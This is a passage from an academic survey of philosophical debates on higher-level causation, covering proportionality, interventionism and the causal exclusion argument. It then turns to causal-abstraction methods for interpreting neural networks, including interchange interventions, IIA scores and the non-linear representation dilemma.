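The monkey's intention also programs for its reaching, in Jackson and Pettit's sense, because any state that realized the intention would have led to the reaching. According to Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), a property makes a difference to an effect if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence.

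Every difference-maker therefore programs for its effect, but some programming properties make no difference. For example, the squareness of Putnam's peg programs for its getting stuck in the round hole, but a large triangular peg would get stuck too, so a peg that isn't square won't necessarily go through. Squareness makes a difference only if the alternatives are limited, for instance to a round peg that fits.

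The two sides can agree about everything in the monkey's table, including that the intention ensures the movement whichever neural state realizes it and that the monkey would have reached without N1. They disagree about which of these states to call causes. List and Menzies say that the intention caused the reaching and N1 did not, while Jackson and Pettit say that N1 (or something at a still lower level) was efficacious and the intention was causally relevant. On either view, blocking N1 would not stop the monkey from reaching if N2 would take its place.

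### Can a cause be too specific?

Denying that N1 is a cause has awkward consequences in other cases. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but any other lethal poison would have killed him too. If causes must be proportional, it seems that drinking poison caused his death and drinking hemlock did not. Similarly, if Lucy destroys a sandcastle by dropping a rock on it, the proportional cause is that something hit it hard enough. That cause doesn't include Lucy, which makes it difficult to blame her.

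Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, concludes that only half of the principle is right. He argues that a cause must be enough for its effect but can include more detail than the effect needs. He imagines a man who checks his calendar each morning, wears a hat every weekday and wears boots only on Fridays. When the man wears both one Friday, it seems true that he wore the hat because the calendar showed a Friday, and also true that he wore it because the calendar showed a weekday. But it is false that he wore the boots because the calendar showed a weekday, since on a Tuesday he would have worn shoes.

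This seems right about hats and hemlock. If it is also right about brains, then the intention doesn't exclude its realizer, N1, as a cause of the reaching, and both are causes, which Kim says cannot happen. Vaassen accepts that his half of the principle can't answer the exclusion argument by itself.

McDonald defends the full principle in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*. She argues that when people say the hemlock killed Socrates, they are comparing his drinking it with his not drinking it, and are not considering other poisons. Given those alternatives, drinking hemlock is proportional to his death. But by the same reasoning, N1 also passes the test if a neuroscientist compares it only with a resting state in which the monkey has no intention. We can then say that N1 is not the cause relative to one set of alternatives, but not that it is no cause at all.

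### Franklin-Hall's objection about variables

Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that whether a cause variable is proportional to its effect depends almost entirely on which alternative values the variable includes. She criticizes Woodward's version of proportionality, which requires each change in the cause variable to go with a change in the effect variable. Suppose the cause variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pigeon from pecking, and changing it back makes the pigeon peck again. This variable therefore meets Woodward's requirement as well as one whose values are red and not red. We can always construct a specific variable like this by pairing the exact state that preceded an event with another exact state that would have prevented it.

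Requiring a good variable to cover all the ways the effect might come about would rule out scarlet and cyan, but it would also make the best cause too broad. A real pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. The best cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

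Another possible remedy is to prefer relationships that hold under a wider range of background conditions. Red targets need light to work, while the smell of food may need moving air, so the long list depends on more conditions than redness alone does. But Franklin-Hall points out that we can put these conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food with enough air moving, or...". No background change could then break the relationship, but the explanation would be even less informative. She concludes that interventionists need an independent limit on which variables are acceptable. They might require variables to correspond to natural properties, or to things people can manipulate.

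McDonald proposes a more modest limit. A variable should describe one kind of property, such as colour, and its values should exclude each other and cover every possibility in the context. The scarlet-and-cyan variable fails unless, say, the targets come from a factory that makes only those two colours. Tickling isn't a colour, and it can happen while the pigeon looks at a red target, so it belongs in a separate variable.

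This deals with both strange variables, but only after someone has decided which kind of property to consider and which possibilities are open. Those decisions needn't be arbitrary, since there are facts about what a factory makes and what a monkey's brain could easily have done. But Franklin-Hall is right that proportionality doesn't settle them. In the monkey's table, for example, N1 would do as well as the intention if we removed the row in which N2 takes its place.

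### Measuring proportionality

So far a cause has either been proportional or not. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, treat proportionality as a matter of degree. They use entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have an entropy of 2 bits. H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains about the effect E once we know the value to which an intervention has set the cause C. Leaving aside how anyone could intervene on an intention, they measure departure from proportionality as

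NVI = [H(E | C) + H(C | E)] / H(C, E),

where H(C, E) is the uncertainty about both together. An NVI of 0 means that the values of cause and effect match one to one, and 1 means that they are unrelated. The term H(C | E) is a penalty for irrelevant detail, because it measures how much about the cause we still couldn't work out from the effect.

Suppose a monkey has four equally common neural states. N1 and N2 realize the intention to reach left, N3 and N4 realize the intention to reach right, and the monkey always does what it intends. The intention and the movement determine each other, so the intention's NVI is 0. The neural state also determines the movement, but the movement leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two neural states produced it, so the neural state's NVI is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The intention is therefore more proportional, as List and Menzies would expect.

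Which cause is more proportional can depend on how finely we describe the effect. If each of the four neural states leads to its own later neural state, and we want to explain which of those occurs, the neural state has an NVI of 0 and the intention has 0.5. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, argue that existing accounts of proportionality don't settle how finely to describe the effect.

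Gebharter and Eronen also doubt that realization-insensitivity is common. If an intention leads to an action with probability 0.7 when one state realizes it and 0.69 when another does, the relation is already sensitive by their definition, and such small differences are probably everywhere in the brain. But their definition is much stricter than List and Menzies's original one, because it requires every realizer to give the effect the same probability. List and Menzies require only that the effect survive some changes of realizer, and a difference of 0.01 does not obviously threaten that.

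Small differences in proportionality are a problem for the idea that only the most proportional candidate is a cause. In one of Gebharter and Eronen's examples, the higher-level state has an NVI of 0.977 and its realizer has an NVI of 0.983. It would be strange if such a small difference made one a cause and the other not.

They think we should compare causes by specificity instead, which measures how much of the uncertainty about the effect we remove by setting the cause:

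specificity = [H(E) − H(E | C)] / H(E).

In the example of the monkey reaching left or right, the intention and the neural state both score 1. Now suppose that a fault makes the monkey reach right whenever it is in N2, although it still intends to reach left. The neural state still scores 1, but the intention's score falls to about 0.38. The intention can never score higher than the neural state, because the neural state fixes the intention. Anyone who knows the neural state can therefore predict the movement at least as well as someone who knows only the intention, and anyone who could set the neural state would have at least as much control over the movement. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a higher-level state has no causal power beyond that of its realizer, and that, practical advantages aside, higher-level explanations can be as good as lower-level ones but never better.

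The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about explanation depends on judging an explanation only by how many questions it lets us answer about what would have happened otherwise. By that measure, adding detail never makes an explanation worse, even if the detail is irrelevant. Yablo, like List and Menzies, thinks irrelevant detail is a fault in a cause, because it suggests that the effect depended on something it didn't. Someone who agrees with them can accept the result about specificity and still say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red.

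## Can a higher-level state be changed on its own?

Gebharter and Eronen assume in their measures that an intervention could set a monkey's intention. But nobody can give a monkey a new intention without changing the neurons that help move its arm. If those neurons count as a separate path to the movement, interventions on intentions are impossible, and interventionism seems to imply that intentions cause nothing.

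### Woodward's test and Baumgartner's argument

Woodward presented the most influential version of interventionism in a 2003 book. He defines causation relative to a set of variables V that includes both the cause X and the effect Y. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all the other variables in V stay fixed. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed.

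Hesslow's example of birth control pills shows why it matters to hold variables fixed. The pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled out, women who took the pills would develop thrombosis as often as women who didn't. The direct effect appears only when we hold pregnancy fixed, for instance by comparing only women who are not pregnant.

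In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010), Michael Baumgartner uses this requirement to argue against higher-level causes. Let M be Jennie's desire for a peach, P the brain state that realizes it, and B the movement of her arm.

1. Suppose that M causes B. Then an intervention on M that changes B must be possible.
2. By definition, such an intervention is statistically independent of every cause of B that acts by a path bypassing M.
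3. P causes B.
4. M supervenes on P but is not identical with it. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so P does not act on B by causing M. The path from P to B therefore bypasses M.
5. From steps 2 to 4, an intervention on M must be independent of P.
6. By supervenience, M cannot change unless P changes, so anything that changes M is correlated with P.
7. No intervention on M with respect to B is possible, so M does not cause B.

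M also fails the other part of the test, because nobody can hold P fixed while changing M. Leaving P out of the set V doesn't avoid this problem, since Woodward's definition of an intervention covers all causes of B, whether or not they are in V.

In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner reaches a conclusion similar to Kim's using a theory on which causes make a difference to their effects, even though such a theory had looked like a way to avoid that conclusion. He points out that his premises are weaker than those of the classical argument. In particular, he doesn't have to assume that effects rarely have two sufficient causes.

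Baumgartner thinks science should settle what desires cause, and he does not believe that they cause nothing. If a definition settles the matter in advance, he thinks we should give up either the definition or the claim that mental states are distinct from physical ones. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already suggested holding fixed the common causes of M and B, but not M's own realizer. Baumgartner replies that this changes Woodward's theory. One such change is to apply the test only where a suitable intervention is possible. That blocks his argument, but the test then can't settle whether Jennie's desire moved her arm, and a nonreductive physicalist wants it to be true that it did.

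### Fat-handed interventions and Woodward's reply

An intervention is fat-handed if it changes its target and also changes something else that affects the outcome by another path. Suppose a gardener switches on an incandescent bulb over a tray of seeds to test whether light makes them sprout. The bulb also warms the soil, so if the seeds sprout, she can't tell whether the light or the warmth caused it. If Baumgartner is right, every intervention on a higher-level state is fat-handed, because it also changes the realizer.

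A gardener can use a cooler lamp to vary light and warmth separately, but no experiment could separate a higher-level state from its realizer in this way. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what we should hold fixed. Holding warmth fixed while changing the light makes sense because the two can vary separately. A room's temperature, however, cannot change while every molecule moves exactly as before, so no experiment could investigate that situation.

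A set of variables meets Woodward's condition of independent fixability if interventions could set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he applies the condition to an example from Lewis. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so the two are not distinct enough for one to cause the other. A state and its realizer also fail the condition, and Woodward concludes that we shouldn't put them in one model as if they were competing causes.

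This restriction on models is not enough to answer Baumgartner. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, put M and P in separate models, so that every model meets the condition. An intervention on M causes M in one model and P in another, so it still affects the arm by two paths, which the original definition of an intervention forbids.

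So Woodward also has to change that definition. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, sets out the revised version, which makes an exception for realizers. An intervention on X may now be correlated with X's realizer and affect Y through it, and we no longer hold the realizer fixed when we test whether X causes Y. Turning up the heating counts as an intervention on a room's temperature even though it also speeds up the molecules. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, says that the intervention changes the realizer at the same time, in a way consistent with the higher-level change.

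One problem with the exception is that if every experiment on M also changes P, no experiment can show whether the change in B came through M, through P or through both. Gebharter and Sekatskaya report that Baumgartner later raised this objection. Woodward can answer that no one could discover M's contribution apart from P by manipulating things, so an interventionist has no reason to look for it. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks M has no effect on B, because they expect the same experimental results.

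We also have to know which variables are realizers before we can apply the test. Someone who wrongly thought that a low barometer reading consisted in low atmospheric pressure would let the pressure vary along with the reading and conclude that low readings cause storms.

### Total cholesterol

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines devised an example that supports Woodward's reply but exposes a further problem. Suppose that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk of heart disease, that another kind, HDL, lowers it, and that total cholesterol is the sum of the two. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (Rellihan 2024) notes that this simplifies the medicine, since a real total also reflects the level of triglycerides.

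Any two of LDL, HDL and total cholesterol determine the third. If we had to hold both HDL and the total fixed while changing LDL, we could never change LDL, and we would have to conclude, absurdly, that LDL doesn't cause heart disease. So we can't require everything else to stay fixed when some of the variables are tied together by definition. This is a good reason to accept Woodward's restriction, even for someone with no interest in minds.

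Intervening on the total raises a further problem. Suppose a patient starts with an LDL of 120, an HDL of 50 and a 10% risk of heart disease. Each extra unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and each extra unit of HDL takes away 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| How we raise the total by 20 | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 50 | 170 | 10% |
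| Through LDL alone | 140 | 50 | 190 | 12% |
| Through HDL alone | 120 | 70 | 190 | 6% |
| Half through each | 130 | 60 | 190 | 9% |

The same rise in total cholesterol can increase or reduce the risk. "Set total cholesterol to 190" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, meaning that its effect depends on how it is done. Two trials could both raise the total to 190 and get opposite results, even if both were run correctly.

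We can see the source of the ambiguity by writing the risk in terms of the total, T:

risk = 8 + 0.1T − 0.3 × HDL.

Even when we know T, the risk depends on HDL. If HDL raised the risk by 0.1 points per unit, as LDL does, the formula would reduce to 0.1T − 7. A total of 190 would then give a risk of 12%, whichever kind of cholesterol had risen.

### When the realizer makes no further difference

Woodward generalizes this into a condition on higher-level causes. Once an intervention has set the higher-level state, changing its realizer must make no further difference to the outcome. Let R be the lower-level variable, and let r₁ and r₂ be any two of its values that realize the same higher-level state. The condition is that

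P(Y | do(R = r₁)) = P(Y | do(R = r₂)).

The temperature of a gas very nearly meets this condition when the outcome is the gas's pressure. Describing the position and momentum of every molecule can take more than 10²⁴ numbers, but at a given temperature and volume, almost none of that detail affects the pressure. Whether a state meets the condition depends on the outcome, however. Macroscopic variables such as temperature and pressure are not enough to explain a gas's specific heat (how much energy it takes to warm the gas), which depends on quantum mechanics.

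List and Menzies also valued causes whose effects still occur when the realizer changes, but they concluded that such a cause can exclude its realizer. Woodward concludes only that, when the condition holds, we can leave out the lower-level details without losing anything from the explanation. He doesn't claim that including them would make the explanation worse.

He also allows the condition to hold only approximately, such as for almost all realizers or for the most likely ones. This makes the condition usable outside physics but reintroduces some ambiguity. The same question arises for interchange interventions in neural networks, because copying activations from one input into the processing of another always installs one particular realizer.

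### Blanchard's dilemma

Blanchard considers cases where the higher-level state belongs to a whole object and the lower-level states belong to its parts. Suppose someone fires a gun at close range and kills a person. The gun cannot fire unless some of its particles change, and each of those particles has at least a slight influence on the exact physical state of the victim's body. Under Woodward's original definition, an intervention on the firing would have to be independent of all those particles. No such intervention is possible, so the definition implies that firing the gun didn't cause the death.

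This also undermines Baumgartner's argument, because the brain state in step 3 is a property of something made of particles. If his reasoning is sound, that brain state doesn't cause the arm to move either. Interventionists therefore have a strong reason to revise the definition, whatever they think about minds.

But the revised definition counts too many things as causes. Imagine a court with three judges that finds a defendant guilty only if all three vote to convict. The first judge always gets nervous when she votes to convict, and she never learns the verdict, so her nervousness comes from her vote and not from the verdict. Because the verdict supervenes on the votes, though, an intervention on the verdict may change her vote, and some of these interventions will change whether she is nervous. The revised definition therefore implies that the verdict causes her nervousness.

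Blanchard thinks the same dilemma affects other interventionist proposals. For example, Polger, Shapiro and Stern judge interventions relative to a chosen set of variables, which lets them leave out the realizer. If a good set has to include whatever its variables depend on, the realizer must be included, and it again excludes the higher-level state. If it doesn't, he argues, wholes will again get credit for what their parts do.

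Woodward's condition on realizers gives the right answer about the court. Seven combinations of votes lead to a verdict of not guilty, and the first judge votes to convict in three of them, so her nervousness depends on how the verdict came about. Blanchard considers a similar remedy, a requirement that causes be proportional to their effects. He rejects it partly because shots at close range don't always kill, so the requirement would imply that the firing was not a cause of the death.

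An approximate version of Woodward's condition can treat the two cases differently. The firing still qualifies if nearly every way of firing the gun at close range would have killed the victim, whereas three combinations out of seven is far from uniform. But we then have to decide how many realizers are enough and how to count them, much as Pettit had to explain what he meant by "most".

### Trouble for functionalism

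Rellihan argues that Woodward's two conditions rule out mental causation on functionalism, the most popular form of nonreductive physicalism. On a simplified functionalist definition, to be in pain is to be in some state that is caused by tissue damage and causes avoidance behaviour, such as pulling a hand away from a stove. Nobody can then be in pain without avoidance behaviour following, so pain and avoidance are not independently fixable, and pain cannot cause avoidance. But the definition requires that it does, so Rellihan concludes that functionalism contradicts itself.

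This problem arises only for pain as functionalists define it. It doesn't affect the nerve activity that realizes pain, because a surgeon could cut the connection between that activity and the muscles.

The argument succeeds against this simplified definition, but functionalists can adopt a looser one. If pain is a state that usually causes avoidance in creatures of a certain kind, a paralysed person can be in pain without moving. Woodward discusses a similar worry about desires. Someone can want a beer without drinking one, or drink one out of politeness without wanting it, so the desire and the drinking are distinct enough for one to cause the other. Rellihan considers defining pain as a state that causes avoidance with a certain probability, and replies that pain is still not distinct from that probability. This is true, but someone who asks why a man pulled his hand away wants an explanation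 of the movement, not of its probability.

His other argument is harder to answer. Functionalists say that humans, octopuses and cyborgs could all feel pain, although very different states realize it. Woodward's other condition requires those realizers to be interchangeable. But if a surgeon replaced the state that realizes a person's pain with the corresponding state of a cyborg, the person would be more likely to have a seizure than to pull their hand away. By contrast, two different gases at the same temperature have the same effect on a thermometer.

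We could limit the condition to realizers found in humans, as Woodward's approximate version permits. Human pain might then count as a cause of human avoidance behaviour. But functionalists wanted to say that pain itself, the state humans share with octopuses, explains the behaviour of both, and the limited claim doesn't establish that.

### Making supervenience probabilistic

Gebharter and Sekatskaya try to avoid the exclusion argument by weakening supervenience. On the usual view, a person's physical state fixes their mental state with certainty. They propose that it need only affect the probabilities. Suppose there are two mental states, m₁ and m₂, and four equally likely physical states:

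| Physical state | Probability of m₁ | Probability of m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| p₄ | 0 | 1 |

The physical state still limits the mental state, since nobody in p₄ can be in m₁. But a person in p₂ could be in either m₁ or m₂. An intervention could therefore change m₁ to m₂ while the physical state stayed at p₂, and step 6 of Baumgartner's argument would fail.

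This blocks the argument, but it gives up what made supervenience attractive to physicalists, since two people in p₂ could be exact physical duplicates and still differ mentally. If changing the mental state moved an arm while the physical state stayed the same, the physical state would not have been sufficient for the movement, which contradicts a strong form of Kim's Closure premise. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept that we may have to choose between abandoning Closure and keeping it but allowing mental states to cause only other mental states.

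The proposal also doesn't help with temperature. The motions of a gas's molecules fix its temperature with certainty, but temperature seems to be a cause just as much as beliefs are. Anyone defending higher-level causes in general still needs something like Woodward's exception for realizers.

### Causation between the levels of a mechanism

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, think that cases in which a whole seems to change its parts never involve causation from a higher level to a lower one. For example, when Hal starts a game of tennis, his muscle cells begin to use more glucose, so something the whole person does seems to have changed what goes on in his cells. They define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized so that together they do something, as the parts of an eye turn light into nerve signals. One thing is at a lower level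 than another if it is a component of the other's mechanism.

They divide Hal's case into two relations. The first is constitutive, since his playing tennis partly consists in nerve signals making his muscles contract. The second is causal and stays at one level. The contractions use up the molecule ATP in his cells and leave ADP, which allows the cells to break down more glucose. Similarly, a heart attack causes a general's tissues to stop working, but her death isn't a further effect, because it consists in their having stopped.

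Craver and Bechtel deny that wholes and parts affect each other causally, for several reasons. Causes should be distinct from their effects, but a whole is not distinct from its parts. Causes usually come first, while a mechanism and its components change together. Causation also typically runs one way, but we can alter a mechanism by altering a part, or alter the part by changing what the whole mechanism does.

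Woodward agrees that a whole doesn't cause its own parts, but he thinks a variable describing the whole can affect a variable describing a part. His main example is the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which affects how easily current flows through the membrane's ion channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to set the voltage of the whole membrane to levels they chose, then measured how the channels responded. Experimenters can also alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. Because the two variables can be set independently, the voltage can cause changes in the channels even though the channels are part of the membrane.

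The two-way influence that Craver and Bechtel emphasize also occurs between ordinary causes. For example, a monkey's rank and its serotonin level each affect the other over time. When the monkey moves to a less competitive troop, its rank rises and its serotonin level goes up. If researchers raise its serotonin with a drug, its rank rises.

This makes it harder to interpret experiments on mechanisms. Craver influentially proposed that a part is relevant to what a mechanism does if changing either the part or the behaviour of the whole would change the other. Romero observes in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) that experiments supporting these claims of relevance look very like those supporting causal claims. If we apply Woodward's original theory directly to these experiments, wholes and parts seem to cause each other, which many philosophers consider incoherent.

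Romero treats these interventions as fat-handed. Persuading Hal to play tennis changes both what he does as a whole person and what his muscles do, and neither change causes the other. Independent fixability helps to distinguish this case from the monkey's. Researchers could in principle raise a monkey's serotonin while keeping the monkey at the bottom of the troop, but nobody could keep Hal playing tennis with all his muscles at rest.

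## Finding and changing higher-level variables in a neural network

Researchers can't change a higher-level state of a neural network without changing some of its activations, but causal abstraction doesn't require them to. A causal abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a simpler one so that corresponding interventions on the two models have matching effects. Here the detailed model is the network, and the simpler one is a short algorithm that researchers think the network might follow. Setting a variable in the algorithm corresponds to setting certain activations in the network, so researchers can do both and check whether the outputs match.

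### Swapping part of the activations

Suppose a network accepts a pair of numbers, x and y, if x + y exceeds 10, and otherwise rejects it. To find out whether it adds the numbers and compares the sum with 10, researchers can take four steps:

1. They write a simple causal model of the task. It has the inputs x and y, an intermediate variable S = x + y, and an output that is "accept" when S > 10.
2. They propose where the network encodes S, such as a few of the activations in one layer.
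3. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Then they run it on the base again, but replace the proposed activations with the values those activations had on the source. This replacement is an interchange intervention.
4. They check whether the output matches what the causal model gives when S has its source value and everything else keeps its base value. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

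Suppose the base input is (3, 4), which the network rejects because the sum is 7, and the source input is (9, 5), which it accepts because the sum is 14. In the causal model, changing S from 7 to 14 while the inputs stay 3 and 4 changes the output to "accept". If the proposed activations encode the sum and the network uses them as the model describes, the network should accept (3, 4) when those activations are replaced with their values from (9, 5).

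Researchers do the same with language models. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Researchers can rerun the sentence about Germany after replacing one component's activations with those from the sentence about France. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries information that the model uses to answer.

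If the network still rejects (3, 4) after the swap, it might encode the sum somewhere else, or have a second copy that the swap didn't change. It might also never compute a sum, since it could get every answer right by comparing x with 10 − y. The failure is therefore evidence against one algorithm at one location, but it doesn't show that the network has no variable for the sum.

A change to "accept" is not conclusive either. If the proposed activations encode only x, swapping in the source's 9 gives 9 + 4 = 13, so the network would also accept. Other sources can distinguish the two hypotheses, as the table shows for the base (3, 4).

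| Source | If the activations encode x + y | If they encode only x |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | 14, accept | 9 + 4 = 13, accept |
| (9, 0) | 9, reject | 9 + 4 = 13, accept |
| (2, 9) | 11, accept | 2 + 4 = 6, reject |

As long as the threshold is always 10, no choice of source can show whether the activations encode the sum or just the verdict, because swapping either one gives the source's output, and so does swapping the whole layer. Researchers can solve this by making the threshold part of the input. Suppose the base is (3, 4) with a threshold of 10, and the source is (9, 5) with a threshold of 20. The network rejects both. Swapping only the sum should make the network compare 14 with 10 and accept, whereas swapping the verdict or the whole layer would still make it reject. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues,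 2025) uses a task with this feature, which asks a language model whether an item's price lies between two amounts that vary from question to question.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs for which the output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction) / (pairs tested).

An IIA of 1 means that the network and the causal model agreed every time. The baseline for comparison is above 0. If the causal model predicts no change for half of the pairs, swapping activations that have no effect on the output will score 0.5.

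### Variables spread over many activations

A network often spreads a variable over many activations and uses each activation for several variables, so researchers also look for directions in the whole list of activations. Let **h**_b and **h**_s be a layer's activations on the base and the source, and let **q** be a direction of length 1. The swap along **q** is

**h**′ = **h**_b + (**q** · **h**_s − **q** · **h**_b) **q**.

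The swap gives the base run the source's value along **q** and leaves everything at right angles to **q** unchanged. The source input determines how far the activation moves, whereas in steering, which also moves activations along a direction, the experimenter chooses the distance.

Distributed alignment search finds **q**, or several such directions, by starting with an arbitrary choice and adjusting it in small steps so that the outputs after swapping match the causal model more often. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

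### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Long before these experiments, philosophers asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough standard, almost any object runs almost any program, because someone can always pair the object's successive states with the program's. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations between the object's parts must also match those in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this kind of matching precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

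They treat the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule that determines each variable's value. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, they require that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run gives the state that a model reaches after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm.

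This requirement rules out ambiguous interventions like the one on total cholesterol. The inputs (9, 5), (8, 6) and (7, 7) may leave the network in three different states. If τ maps all three states to S = 14, then installing any of them counts as setting S to 14, and the network's output must be the same each time. This is Woodward's condition that changing the realizer makes no further difference. Experiments test it on only a sample of realizers.

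*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind doesn't establish which part of the network encodes which variable. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables. Geiger and colleagues also allow translating the network first, which means redescribing its activations with a reversible function, such as a rotation of the axes. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network.

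Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Geiger and others had earlier found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after they rotated the activations, because grouping individual neurons was not enough.

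The account depends heavily on which translations it permits. Imagine a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, in a separate step, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair separately. But whether the first pair matches and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable translation turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. This translation makes the interventions very strange, because to set "the first pair matches" to false, an experimenter has to replace the rule that computes the final answer with one that uses only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense but doubt that the algorithm explains how the circuit succeeds.

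### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the translation, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that performs it. The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. It also assumes that:

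- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
- the network does the task correctly.

The network that compares x with 10 − y shows why the theorem is plausible. If each input produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible function can recover x and y from them, add the two, and put the sum in its own coordinate. After the swap, the function has to turn the new coordinates back into activations, and it can be built so that the network converts those activations into the right output. The network then responds exactly as if it had computed a sum, although the addition happened only in the researchers' function.

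The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of the Pythia language models, and only the two larger ones learned the task. With a flexible non-linear function, they could match the algorithm to all four. They reached an IIA of 100% even on untrained models with random weights.

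The largest of these models, with 410 million weights, began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear function scored almost perfectly both before training and throughout it. Linear functions scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex function reached an IIA of over 80% on a small network with random weights.

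The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can find it. On the task with the two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with their non-linear function. When they trained the function on 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1,280,000 examples it fitted no more than 55%. In the task with names, the function failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training. The result therefore seriously undermines the idea that a perfect score proves that a network uses an algorithm, but it doesn't show that researchers will get a perfect score whatever they try.

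### More than one correct explanation

Simple mappings can also allow too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and check them. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They matched the variables of two XOR algorithms directly to groups of neurons and found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

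The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count two mappings as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network has to pass information from layer to layer, so the same variable may appear in two places because one layer passed it to another. Finding two different algorithms with perfect scores is more serious, because they give different accounts of which intermediate steps lead to the output.

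One response is to stop looking for a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are many useful ways to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge them by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. This is convincing when two explanations describe different levels, as when one biologist studies an organ and another its cells, but less so for the two XOR algorithms, which describe the same behaviour at the same level. Researchers can use either algorithm to control the output, but they still have to choose between them to explain how the network reached it.

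### Restricting the mapping

A natural response to the theorem is to permit only linear mappings, such as rotations. Later layers can easily use information encoded along a direction, so a linear mapping is more likely to pick out something the network itself uses. The results from different stages of training support this, because the scores for linear mappings improved roughly as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and some networks may encode variables non-linearly, which a linear search would miss.

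Linear mappings can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. We can describe the model's activations with two coordinates, the first for this neuron and the second for a direction that controls the verb. The verb is plural when the second coordinate is above 0. With invented numbers, a sentence about a man has the activations (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about a woman has (1, −0.5), so both get singular verbs.

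Now swap along the diagonal between the two coordinates, **q** = (1, 1)/√2, with the man's sentence as the base and the woman's as the source. The values along **q** are −1.5/√2 and 0.5/√2, so the swap adds (2/√2)**q** = (1, 1) to the base:

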